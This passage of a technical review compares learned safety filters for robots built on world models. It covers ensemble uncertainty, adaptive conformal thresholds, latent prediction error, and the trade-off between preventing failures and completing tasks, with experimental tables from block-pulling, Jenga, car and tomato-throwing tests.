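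Adding the extra term is reasonable when only the ranking of actions matters, but a safety filter also depends on where the value crosses zero. The term shifts that boundary and raises the value of every recorded action, including those that led to failures. Seo and colleagues therefore used held-out data to choose a new switching threshold for these filters.

The block-pulling experiments tested two versions. The CQL filter learned from recorded transitions, without imagined rollouts. The other, based on a method called COMBO, applied the same conservative term to imagined transitions.

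| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Safe recordings only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |

Both conservative filters failed more often than LatentSafe, which has no protection against uncertainty. COMBO replaced more than half of the robot's actions and still failed as often as the unfiltered policy, so its caution was in the wrong places. UNISafe failed in 20% of trials. These results come from one task and from Seo and colleagues' adaptations of methods designed to maximize reward, so a conservative filter designed for safety might do better.

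### Training on safe recordings only

For the filter in the last row of the table, Seo and colleagues trained the world model and safety value function only on 1,500 successful demonstrations and treated everything else as unfamiliar. This is attractive on real hardware because the data can be collected without breaking anything.

The filter trained without recordings of failures reduced failures only slightly more than LatentSafe did. Such recordings show the world model how a block begins to tip, and the failure classifier can detect the result. Without them, the filter has to rely on the uncertainty score alone. The amount of data may also explain part of the difference from UNISafe, which was trained on 3,000 recordings.

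The same approach worked well for the car that had to stay near the center line, where the boundary of the training data nearly matched the boundary of the hazard. But when a robot handles blocks, many unfamiliar movements are harmless, and a small change to a familiar one can bring down the stack.

### Stopping when the safety policy is uncertain too

UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. If a strange camera image or an outside disturbance takes it somewhere unfamiliar, the safety policy may have no basis for choosing an action either. Seo and colleagues warn that it may then act randomly or make the situation worse. They add a third option to the switching rule:

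- if V(z̃′) > δ, the robot executes the task policy's action;
- if V(z̃′) ≤ δ and D(z, π(z)) ≤ ε, it executes the safety policy's action;
- otherwise, it halts and asks for human help.

Here z̃′ is the augmented state the model predicts after the task policy's action. The extra check needs no additional training, because it applies the existing ensemble and threshold to the safety policy's action.

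Seo and colleagues demonstrated the rule on a real robot arm in a Jenga task. A remote operator tried to grasp a block and then pushed it to the right, which was unsafe. In one demonstration, the target block was a different color from the one in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold, so the filter corrected the push and the robot carried on. When the camera images differed much more from the training data, even the safety policy's action scored above the threshold, and the robot halted.

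The color change shows that a new appearance doesn't always stop the robot, which is useful because a detector that halted at every visual difference would be impractical. But these are individual demonstrations, and Seo and colleagues don't report how often the rule halts unnecessarily or fails to halt when it should.

The rule can miss a strange image if the encoder maps it to an ordinary latent state. Both policies' actions may then have low scores, and the robot will continue. The rule also checks only the safety policy's next action, so the robot may begin an evasive maneuver and a step later have no familiar way to finish it.

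Halting is safe only if the robot can stop without causing a failure. An arm beside a Jenga tower usually can, but an arm holding a tilted bag of candy may spill the candy by staying still. The Dubins car can't halt at all, because it moves at a constant speed.

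## Correcting the filter with prediction errors observed at run time

Ensemble disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. The members learn from the same recordings, so if the world changes after training, they may all predict the old behavior and agree. The robot's next observation provides separate evidence because it shows what the last action did. A filter can compare this observation with the prediction and become more cautious when the two differ.

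### A car that moves faster than its model predicts

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a Dubins car at normal speed. They tested several filters on a map with the slippery zone, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the zone at the tenth time step, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed, and it stayed below the calibrated threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Maps of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The car also crashed when LatentSafe was the filter.

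The extra speed is dangerous because it widens the car's turns. With the car and obstacle that Seo and colleagues used, a car heading straight for the center must start turning about 0.52 metres before the obstacle's edge. At 1.5 times the speed and the same turn rate, its minimum turning radius grows from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, and it must start turning about 0.70 metres before the edge. A filter that relies on the old speed would act about 0.18 metres too late.

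An ensemble can also miss errors when the world hasn't changed. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a simulated-driving world model whose imagined states lost information about obstacles. Ensemble disagreement identified the obstacles no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. The planner avoided none of the obstacles unless the simulator supplied their coordinates.

### ACoFi's adaptive threshold

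Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, present a filter called ACoFi that adjusts its switching threshold while the robot runs. It checks whether the critic's value for the last action still looks right after the next observation. If Q(z, a) is the critic's value for action a, the updated value is:

Rₜ = (1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min{ ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁) }

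This is the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation, with the observed next latent state in place of an imagined one. ACoFi's score counts only errors in the dangerous direction, where the critic's value was too high:

sₜ = max{ Q(zₜ, aₜ) − Rₜ, 0 }

The filter converts these scores into an allowance q using adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it keeps correcting the threshold during deployment, so it doesn't need exchangeable data. With a target miss rate α and a step size λ, the update is:

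αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the allowance (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The next allowance is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of all the scores so far. Huriot and colleagues set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05 for their car, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each other step raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. If αₜ starts at 0.2, three misses in a row move the allowance from the 80th percentile of the scores to the 92nd.

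ACoFi accepts the task policy's action only if its value passes the adaptive threshold:

q + γε + (1 − γ) ℓ(z)

The constant ε is a small safety buffer. Suppose γ is 0.98, ε is 0.1 and the current margin is 0.8. With q at 0, the threshold is about 0.11, so the filter allows an action with a value of 0.35. If recent errors raise q to 0.3, the threshold becomes about 0.41 and the safety policy takes over. After too many misses, q becomes infinite, which forces a switch to the safety policy.

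Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a Dubins car whose task policy ignored obstacles. They trained the filter at a constant speed, then varied the speed, the steering or both at random on every step. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Test | Low-value steps, no filter | Low-value steps, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Steps under the safety policy, fixed threshold | Steps under the safety policy, ACoFi |
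|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

A low-value step is one where the learned safety value was 0.1 or lower. The car still reached its goal five times in every run.

In a harder driving task with movable obstacles, the number of steps with a negative safety value fell from 287 in 1,000 without a filter to 140 with a fixed threshold. With ACoFi, it fell to between 20 and 54, depending on α. But the filtered cars reached only about one goal per run, whichever threshold they used, compared with 5.9 for the unfiltered car.

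These counts come from the learned safety value, so they don't directly measure collisions. The guarantee has the same limitation because it also applies to the learned value. In the long run, on at least a fraction 1 − α of steps, the learned value of the next state stays above a bound that ACoFi computes. A step into a dangerous state still counts as a success if the critic gives that state a high value.

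### How a critic can agree with itself inside a wrong model

ACoFi also crashed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, so the threshold didn't adapt in time. The critic's updated value was at least as high as its original one, as though the car were becoming safer.

For example, suppose the critic has learned from the old dynamics that a car can still turn away until it is 0.52 metres from the obstacle, and it gives every earlier position on the approach a value of 0.4. A car at 0.80 metres is predicted to move to 0.75 but slides to 0.725. The prediction is wrong by half a normal step, but ACoFi's score is zero because the predicted and actual positions have the same value. The score is still zero at 0.70 metres, where the faster car has to start turning.

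In this example the critic receives the observation but evaluates it with what it learned from the wrong model. This doesn't contradict ACoFi's own results, because the random speeds in those tests averaged out to the training speed, while the slippery zone always makes the car faster.

### Searching near the prediction for the worst case

Cao and Bansal avoid this problem by measuring the error before the critic evaluates anything. Their signal is the latent prediction error, the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation:

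eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. It computes eₜ and adds it to a record of earlier errors.
2. It updates αₜ by adaptive conformal inference and takes the matching quantile of the recorded errors as a radius q.
3. It reduces the radius to a fixed cap, q_max, if q is larger.
4. It predicts the next latent state for the task policy's action.
5. It searches within the radius of that prediction for the lowest safety value, V̄, and applies the usual switching rule to V̄.

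In symbols, the last step computes:

V̄(ẑₜ₊₁) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ min(qₜ₊₁, q_max)

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, the value falls by at most 1 per unit of latent distance, and the switching threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 0.1, V̄ is at least 0.3 and the task policy continues. With a radius of 0.3, V̄ could be as low as 0.1, which would trigger the safety policy. The search uses gradient descent, which moves step by step toward lower values and returns any point that leaves the permitted region to it. It can miss the lowest value if the critic's values have several local minima.

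In the slippery zone, the latent prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. The critic and the safety policy stayed the same. The method changes the timing of the filter's interventions, but the evasive maneuver still comes from a policy trained on the old dynamics.

The cap keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to any physical state. Cao and Bansal set it from held-out trajectories, much as UNISafe sets its threshold, and they use the full cap at the start of a run, when few errors are available. ACoFi starts with no allowance. But the cap also limits how far the filter can adapt. If held-out trajectories from familiar conditions give a cap of 2 and a change in the world causes prediction errors of 5, the search region won't contain the state that actually occurs.

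A region defined by plain distance can also have the wrong shape, because latent states that are close together can be physically far apart, and vice versa. Seo and Bajcsy tried such a region in LUCID, their worst-case filter, which searches during training. For the car with randomly reversed steering, the distance-based version labeled 79% of the safe states unsafe. For the car that disturbances pushed off course, it labeled 25% of the unsafe states safe. With their own measure, which compares probability distributions, these figures were 4% and 7%. Cao and Bansal's search region is also a distance-based ball, though this test didn't cover a radius that adapts at run time.

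### How often the error can exceed the radius

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the latent prediction error exceeds the radius that the filter uses. For a trajectory of T steps, with q̄ₜ for the capped radius, the theorem is:

P( share of steps with eₜ > q̄ₜ ≤ α + α_traj + r_T ) ≥ 1 − α_cal

r_T = (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ)

Here α_traj and α_cal are the two error levels used to set the cap. The proof adds two limits, because an error can exceed the capped radius only by exceeding q or q_max.

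The limit for q follows from the update rule. Over T steps, the updates change αₜ by λ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. αₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the radius becomes infinite, which prevents further misses, and above 1 every step counts as a miss. The number of misses therefore stays close to αT. The limit for q_max comes from calibration on whole trajectories.

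In their simulated arm task, Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, α_cal = 0.05 and λ = 0.05. For 200 steps:

r_T = (0.8 + 0.05)/(200 × 0.05) = 0.085

The limit is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.085 = 0.385, so with probability at least 0.95, the error exceeds the radius on at most 77 of the 200 steps (38.5%). The table gives the limit for other lengths and for the looser settings of the hardware test, where α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25.

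| Steps | Simulation settings, probability at least 0.95 | Hardware settings, probability at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No limit | No limit |
| 50 | 64% | 79% |
| 200 | 38.5% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 31.7% | 46.7% |

The figures are somewhat pessimistic because r_T covers both too many and too few misses, and only too many matter here. The same sum limits the excess to fewer than five misses above 20% of the steps, which would lower the 200-step limit in simulation from 38.5% to about 32%.

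Even so, the theorem gives only weak protection. It limits the number of steps but not their timing, so all 77 could come just before a failure. It also doesn't establish that the safety value is right inside the search region, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Only the cap, not the adaptive part, depends on this assumption. A slippery zone missing from the calibration data violates it, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own recovery actions can too.

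### Throwing a tomato into a trash can

For their hardware test, Cao and Bansal had a robot arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts by a human operator, then replayed recorded action sequences under four filters: LatentSafe, ACoFi, UNISafe and their own. They tested each filter on 20 failing and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

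On throws like those in the training data, all four filters rescued many of the failing attempts. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method did well. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, and an ensemble can detect that kind of novelty before the action happens.

In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten time steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second. The new method still rescued many throws, twice as many as the best of the other filters. In the example Cao and Bansal show, UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold. They suggest that old images lead to wrong predictions that still resemble the ensemble's training data.

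Replays are a limited test because the recorded actions can't change in response to the filter. UNISafe also couldn't stall during the replays, although it often did in the simulated arm task.

Because the new method searches for the worst case, it needed 39.6 milliseconds per step on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 for the other methods. That fits within the 66.7 milliseconds available at the robot's 15 steps per second, but it would be too slow at 30 steps per second.

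### The error appears only after the action

The filter can observe a prediction error only after the robot acts, so it can't use the error to reject the action that first reveals the problem. Cao and Bansal call their method reactive for this reason.

The radius may also take a few steps to grow. Suppose that a car has driven for 40 steps with small errors, that αₜ is 0.2, and that every slippery step then produces an error ten times as large. After one or two slippery steps, the quantile still falls among the small errors. After three, αₜ has dropped to 0.08 and the quantile falls among the large ones. At 1.5 metres per second, the car covers about 22 centimetres in those three 0.05-second steps. Because it needs another 0.70 metres to turn away, it can avoid the obstacle only if it entered the slippery zone at least 0.93 metres from it.

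Some failures happen too quickly for the filter to correct itself. If a robot lifts an open bag of candy in a way that isn't in the recorded data, the first large prediction error may occur only as the candy spills. UNISafe could reject that lift in advance if its ensemble members disagreed about the outcome. Prediction error and ensemble disagreement therefore cover different cases, and a filter could use both, but it would also tend to reject harmless unfamiliar actions, as UNISafe does.

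### Errors that don't come from ignorance

The latent prediction error combines what the model hasn't learned with real randomness. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) illustrates the difference with a simulated grid where half the cells show a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels on every visit. The best possible forecast is 0.5 for each pixel, so the error in those cells never falls below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that exploration methods based on prediction error lead agents toward noise instead of anything they can learn.

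The same must apply to a safety filter that uses the error, since the formula doesn't separate the two sources. For example, in one of Cao and Bansal's robot runs, the error spiked midway because the tomato bounced chaotically as the arm took hold of the dustpan. Some caution may be right then, because a random outcome can also be unsafe. But the filter keeps the large errors in its record, so a harmless bounce could widen the radius later, when the robot's motion is predictable again.

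A change in appearance can have the same effect. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested three world models and found that reversing the actions raised the error in all of them, as it should. Changing colors also raised the error, although the physical state in the simulator stayed the same. In one model, color changes raised the error more than reversed actions did at the two highest levels of visible change tested. A filter based on prediction error might therefore intervene more often when the lighting changes.

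The prediction error also doesn't show whether the model or the sensor is wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mismatch to identify faulty sensors. When an agent has several sensors, the method selects the readings that best match the world model's prediction. When it has only one, the agent ignores any image that looks too corrupted and acts on the predicted state. This helped simulated cars cope with problems such as glare and blocked cameras.

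That response is appropriate when the camera is faulty, but it could be harmful in the slippery zone, where the observations are right and the model is out of date. Cao and Bansal's filter doesn't need to distinguish the two cases because it becomes more cautious in both.

### How an encoder can hide the error

Training an RSSM pulls the inferred latent state toward the predicted one, so the inferred state isn't an independent measurement. If the encoder gave the new image too little weight, the latent prediction error would be too small. Cao and Bansal didn't test for this, but it follows from how they compute the error.

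Suppose the latent state is a single number and the real system moves 0.1 further than predicted at every step. The encoder corrects only 20% of the gap between prediction and reality.

| Slippery steps so far | Gap between prediction and reality | Latent prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Many | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The prediction error does rise, so the filter eventually gets a warning. But the error levels off at a fifth of the true gap, and a search within 0.10 of the prediction wouldn't reach a real state 0.50 away. In the slippery-car test, the error rose sharply on entry, so that encoder evidently gave the image enough weight. If an encoder leaves a hazard, such as the glass bottle on the floor, out of both the predicted and observed states, the hazard adds nothing to the error.

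Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, address a related problem known as posterior collapse, where the latent state no longer depends on the image. Their detector measures surprise as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior and the prior. Instead of a fixed threshold, it compares the surprise with two further predictions that the model makes with its memory erased. It treats an observation as normal if:

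KL(posterior ‖ prior) ≤ KL(posterior ‖ neither memory nor image) − KL(posterior ‖ image only)

The right-hand side measures how much the image alone helps explain the posterior. If the encoder ignores the image once its memory is gone, the two terms cancel and the limit is zero, so even a slight surprise raises an alarm. The test can still fail if the posterior exactly equals the prior, because the surprise is then zero. Zollicoffer and colleagues designed the detector to halt or retrain an agent in games and simulated control tasks, and didn't use it to adjust a safety filter.

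### Monitors without a corrective policy

Other researchers use the same kinds of signal only to raise an alarm. *Foresight* (2026) presents a monitor for long manipulation tasks, trained on predicted latent states and labels marking each whole attempt as a success or failure. The monitor detected failures in simulation and on real robots. The main limitation listed in the paper is the computing time of large world models, which may be too long for a fast-moving robot.

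Ward and colleagues' failure detector for two-armed robots is trained only on recordings of successful runs. Besides the cable-plugging robot, they tested it on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They recolored the block in some runs and reduced or removed its friction in others. The world model's predicted spread was generally higher with each of these changes than in normal runs, so a model's uncertainty can sometimes reveal the kind of change in dynamics that the slippery car's ensemble missed. Because the spread also responds to color, a harmless change in the background could cause a false alarm, as they acknowledge.

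On the cable task, the predicted spread did slightly better than the latent prediction error, but the test set was too small to settle which signal is better. Ward and colleagues suggest that a single prediction can match the outcome by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. In one recording, the uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable.

The detector could not use that warning to save the cable because it has no safety policy and cannot compare actions. Ward and colleagues propose a future version that would search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted uncertainty. Such a search could have the same problem Tian and colleagues found in planners, where more optimization sometimes selected for the model's errors.

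## How much useful behavior survives

A filter that counts uncertain transitions as failures can become so restrictive that it keeps a robot from spilling candy by never letting it pick up the bag. The filter's failure rate therefore means little without the number of tasks the robot still completes.

### What the experiments count

Seo and colleagues and Cao and Bansal both sort episodes by how they end:

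- In a safe success, the robot finishes the task with no failure on the way.
- In a failure, the robot violates the safety constraint, for example by dropping a block.
- In an incompletion, the episode ends with neither a failure nor the task done.

The shares add up to 100%, so every failure that a filter prevents becomes either a success or an incompletion.

Seo and colleagues also report the share of actions that the filter overrode by using the safety policy instead of the task policy. This share measures how often a filter interferes but not how much the task suffers. Overriding 2% of the actions can ruin the task if the gripper has to pull at those moments, whereas overriding a third does no harm if the safety policy is steadying a block that would otherwise fall.

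Seo and Bajcsy give the clearest example of a robot that avoids failure but never completes its task. In their simulated pouring task, where an arm slides one block off another, they ran their worst-case filter, LUCID, without the novelty detector that excludes implausible outcomes. With the blocks' mass and friction fixed, the failure and success rates both fell to 0%, so this version would rank first if filters were compared by failures alone. With the complete filter and a DreamerV3 task policy, the robot failed in 18% of episodes and succeeded in 81%, compared with 56% and 43% for the unfiltered policy.

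Extreme caution doesn't guarantee safety either. When mass and friction varied, the DreamerV3 policy never finished the task under the filter that lacked the detector, but it still had safety failures in 43% of episodes. A safety policy has little basis for choosing the safest action when every action is predicted to end in failure. When Seo and Bajcsy used such pessimistic predictions to choose among candidate actions, the predictions showed failures even after safe actions, so they no longer separated good candidates from bad ones.

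### Block pulling over 1,000 starts

In Seo and colleagues' block-pulling task, UNISafe cut the DreamerV3 task policy's failure rate from 41% to 20% over 1,000 random starts. Successes rose from 58% to 72% and incompletions from 1% to 8%. UNISafe overrode 37.7% of the actions, about five times as many as LatentSafe.

They repeated the test with a diffusion policy, which imitates demonstrations by refining random noise into actions. It learned from 200 safe demonstrations. They also ran both policies in the hard setting, which has more varied blocks. Each cell below gives the result without a filter, then with UNISafe.

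| Task policy | Setting | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Normal | 58% → 72% | 41% → 20% | 1% → 8% | 0% → 38% |
| Diffusion | Normal | 52% → 57% | 44% → 15% | 4% → 28% | 0% → 38% |
| DreamerV3 | Hard | 48% → 64% | 52% → 22% | 0% → 14% | 0% → 40% |
| Diffusion | Hard | 17% → 38% | 58% → 31% | 25% → 31% | 0% → 22% |

UNISafe raised the success rate in every row, so it did more than stop the robot. But the share of prevented failures that became successes varied a lot. With DreamerV3 in the normal setting, failures fell by 21 percentage points and successes rose by 14. With the diffusion policy, failures fell by 29 points and successes rose by only 5, so most of the episodes that UNISafe kept from failing ended with the block still in the stack.

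The filter overrode the same share of actions with both policies, so more frequent intervention doesn't explain this difference. A more likely cause is how well each policy can continue once it gets control back. DreamerV3 learned by trial and error in the simulator, so it had probably practiced from many awkward positions. The diffusion policy had seen only safe demonstrations and may not know how to continue after the safety policy has moved the arm. The hard setting fits this explanation less well, because successes with the diffusion policy rose by 21 points there while failures fell by 27, although the policy finished few tasks to begin with.

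Filtering also raised the average episode length from 61 to 96 steps with DreamerV3 and from 87 to 150 with the diffusion policy in the normal setting. Part of this increase comes from preventing early failures, which cut episodes short.

A filter can make the robot less safe. With the diffusion policy, LatentSafe raised the failure rate from 44% to 51% in the normal setting and from 58% to 62% in the hard one. In the hard-setting example from Seo and colleagues, LatentSafe detected the danger too late, and its safety policy then moved the robot abruptly, causing a failure.

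### When a safer filter finishes fewer tasks

The choice of uncertainty score affects completion more than it affects failure. Seo and colleagues ran the normal block-pulling task with the DreamerV3 policy and four versions of UNISafe.

| Uncertainty score | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence (standard) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
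| Density of the latent state and action | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The variance of the means produced the lowest failure rate, but the robot finished fewer tasks than it did with no filter. With 1,000 starts, chance alone can shift each rate by two or three points, which could explain the gap between 18% and 20% but not the one between 54% and 72%. Seo and colleagues attribute the excess caution to the score's failure to separate randomness from ignorance.

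Whether a few prevented failures justify many unfinished tasks depends on what each costs. Cao and Bansal argue that failures are worse, because they are irreversible, whereas an incompletion leaves everything intact and the robot can try again. Suppose that a success costs nothing, an incompletion costs 1, and a failure costs F. The average cost per episode is then:

- 0.20F + 0.08 for the standard score;
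- 0.18F + 0.28 for the variance of the means;
- 1 for a robot that stays switched off.

On these figures, the variance of the means is never the best choice. It beats the standard score only if F is above 10, but once F is above 4.6, leaving the robot off is better than running it with either filter. By the same calculation, UNISafe, which still allows one failure in five, is useful only where failures are fairly minor.

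### What replayed Jenga failures can measure

For their hardware test, Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 720 recordings of a robot arm at a Jenga tower: 480 successes, 90 failures, and 150 random movements that touched nothing. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, with a filter checking each action. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, and LatentSafe overrode 8%.

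UNISafe used a switching threshold of 0.05 and LatentSafe used 0.2. Seo and colleagues raised LatentSafe's threshold because its safety values were inflated and a low threshold would rarely have triggered the filter. A higher threshold makes a filter more cautious, so this choice helped LatentSafe on failure rate. The 74-point difference is also much too large to be chance, even with only 50 replays.

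However, a replay can't show whether the robot would have finished its turn. The recorded actions are changes in the gripper's position, so if the safety policy moves the gripper two centimetres to the left, every later action starts two centimetres off. A person or a task policy would adjust, but the recorded actions are fixed. The test would count a failure as prevented whether the filter froze the arm or steadied the block so that play could continue. The 50 sequences also contain no successful play, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe interrupts a good move.

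Seo and Bajcsy's pouring task suggests that replaying recorded actions can understate how much a filter helps a policy succeed. They replayed 100 successful recordings by a human operator, each under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. LUCID cut failures from 47% to 11%, but successes barely changed, from 33% to 34%. With a live DreamerV3 policy in the same task, LUCID raised successes from 44% to 73%. The comparison is loose because the two tests started from different behavior, but only the live policy could adapt after LUCID intervened.

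Seo and colleagues also had a person play Jenga by remote control while UNISafe ran. The operator could tilt and extract a block freely, and the filter intervened when the movements became erratic. This is better evidence of useful behavior than the replays, but it is a demonstration with no completion rate.

### Why UNISafe stalled in another group's test

Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe with a live policy and found a much larger loss of useful behavior. In their simulation, an arm had to pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. The live policy was a diffusion policy trained on 600 runs.

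Cao and Bansal first ran the filters under normal conditions, then introduced two kinds of mismatch between the world model and the simulator. In one, they changed the length of a time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2. In the other, they gave the world model images that were two or four steps old. Under mismatch, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. Their own filter, which becomes more cautious when it detects prediction errors, had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

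In the run that Cao and Bansal illustrate, UNISafe's disagreement score repeatedly crossed its threshold, and each time the safety policy took over and the arm stalled. They suggest that the ensemble disagrees more often in this task than in the Dubins car task because the images, actions and contacts are much more varied. Since UNISafe treats every such disagreement as a failure, large parts of the latent space get low safety values. Cao and Bansal's own filter doesn't avoid regions just because they are unfamiliar. In their example, its safety policy pulled the arm away from the vase, the safety value rose, and the task policy regained control.

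Cao and Bansal's results are closer to Seo and colleagues' than the descriptions suggest. Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe as effective without being overly conservative, but they also report 28% incompletions with a diffusion policy and no added mismatch. They attribute stalling to uncertainty scores that react to randomness. A score that ignores randomness can still be high for a new but harmless movement, and Cao and Bansal's mismatches probably produced many of those.

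Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished under mismatch. In their account, the filter must return the robot to a recoverable state, and the task policy must then continue from there, which it was never trained to do.

Each group tested its own method and chose the thresholds. Cao and Bansal used a switching threshold of 0.15 for every filter, after tuning it to balance safety and performance. The same threshold can be stricter for one filter than for another, because different training methods produce safety values on different scales. LatentSafe's values in the Jenga test, for example, were inflated. Neither group reports failures and incompletions across a range of thresholds, which would show whether one filter is better or merely more cautious.

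### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

UNISafe uses novelty as a stand-in for danger, so it blocks some harmless actions, and better uncertainty estimates can't fix this. Suppose a task policy proposes 100 actions, of which 20 are unfamiliar and 2 of those 20 would cause a failure. A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 20 unfamiliar actions, so the filter prevents 2 failures and blocks 18 harmless actions. To block fewer harmless actions while still preventing both failures, the filter would need some information about what the unfamiliar actions lead to.

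The Dubins car test with the circular obstacle shows how common such harmless novelty can be. The map extends 1 metre from its center in each direction, and the obstacle at the center has a radius of 0.5 metres. Because the car's tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 metres, the only circles that fit inside the map go around the obstacle. A car that doesn't circle the obstacle must eventually drive off the map, which is safe but unfamiliar to the world model.

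UNISafe's good results in this test therefore depend on Seo and colleagues' decision to waive the uncertainty penalty whenever the car's true position was outside the map. Without access to the true position, the filter would have counted many safe escapes as failures.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, under which a robot's detector should ignore new colors or lighting and respond only to changes that affect the task, such as more obstacles. It compares the robot's costs in the new environments, which measure how poorly it does the task, with a guaranteed bound on the policy's performance in the training environments. If the walls are a new color but the robot navigates as well as before, its costs are no reason to raise an alarm.

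A safety filter can't use this method as is, because the robot has to act in the new environment before anyone knows the outcomes, and one of those outcomes may be the collapse that the filter was meant to prevent. The method is better suited to checking a site with harmless trial runs than to approving a single risky action.

Novelty explains only part of a filter's caution. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* shows that a filter must refuse some actions even in familiar situations if its encoder represents safe and unsafe situations the same way.

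### Making harmless actions familiar

The most direct remedy is to record more of what the robot might safely do. Seo and colleagues expect the region UNISafe counts as uncertain to shrink as the dataset grows, and in the Dubins car test LatentSafe matched UNISafe once the data were varied enough. Their Jenga recordings all used nearly the same arrangement of blocks. The filter can recognize a very different tower as unfamiliar, but it can't help anyone continue the game with it. Seo and colleagues believe that demonstrations with more varied towers would fix this.

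Random extra recordings are an inefficient way to fill the gaps. Seo and colleagues suggest using the ensemble's disagreement as a reward for exploration, much as Hansen and Wang used predicted hallucinations to choose new trajectories. The robot would seek out the transitions that its filter currently refuses. Harmless transitions would become familiar, and failures would provide useful labeled examples.

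Filtering conflicts with exploration. A robot running UNISafe stays among familiar transitions, so its daily recordings add little information about the ones it avoids. The filter could remain overcautious for years because the robot doesn't collect the evidence needed to correct it. To get that evidence, someone has to switch the filter off or relax it where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or with a tower of foam blocks. Seo and colleagues list safe exploration as future work.

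### Making smaller corrections

A filter can also preserve more of the task by changing the task policy's action instead of replacing it. Nakamura and colleagues do this with LatentCBF. The filter samples many possible actions, discards those that give up too much safety, and executes the remaining one that is closest to what the task policy wanted. An action a passes if:

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ ρ · (V(z) − ε)

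Q(z, a) is the critic's value for the action, V(z) is the value of the safest action, and ε is a small buffer. The constant ρ sets how much of the remaining safety the action must preserve. With V(z) at 0.45, ε at 0.05 and ρ at 0.85, an action needs a value of at least 0.39. A steep lift with a value of 0.10 would fail, but a switching filter with a threshold of 0.05 would allow it. LatentCBF might choose a slower lift with some sliding instead. It intervenes earlier than a switching filter, but each intervention can be smaller.

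On a simulated Dubins car, this reduced the average correction by 45%, from 2.0 to 1.1 radians per second, with no collisions in 100 runs. The benefit was larger with the real bag of Skittles, where the switching filter had mostly stalled. Nakamura and colleagues chose three starting arrangements to bring out different behavior in the task policy. The table shows how often the robot lifted the bag without spilling it.

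| Task policy's usual behavior from this start | No filter | Switching filter | LatentCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Safe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| All trials | 38% | 38% | 80% |

Neither filter spilled any candy, and neither interfered when the task policy was already safe. When the policy began badly, the switching filter held the bag down, while LatentCBF could steer the gripper toward a grasp that worked.

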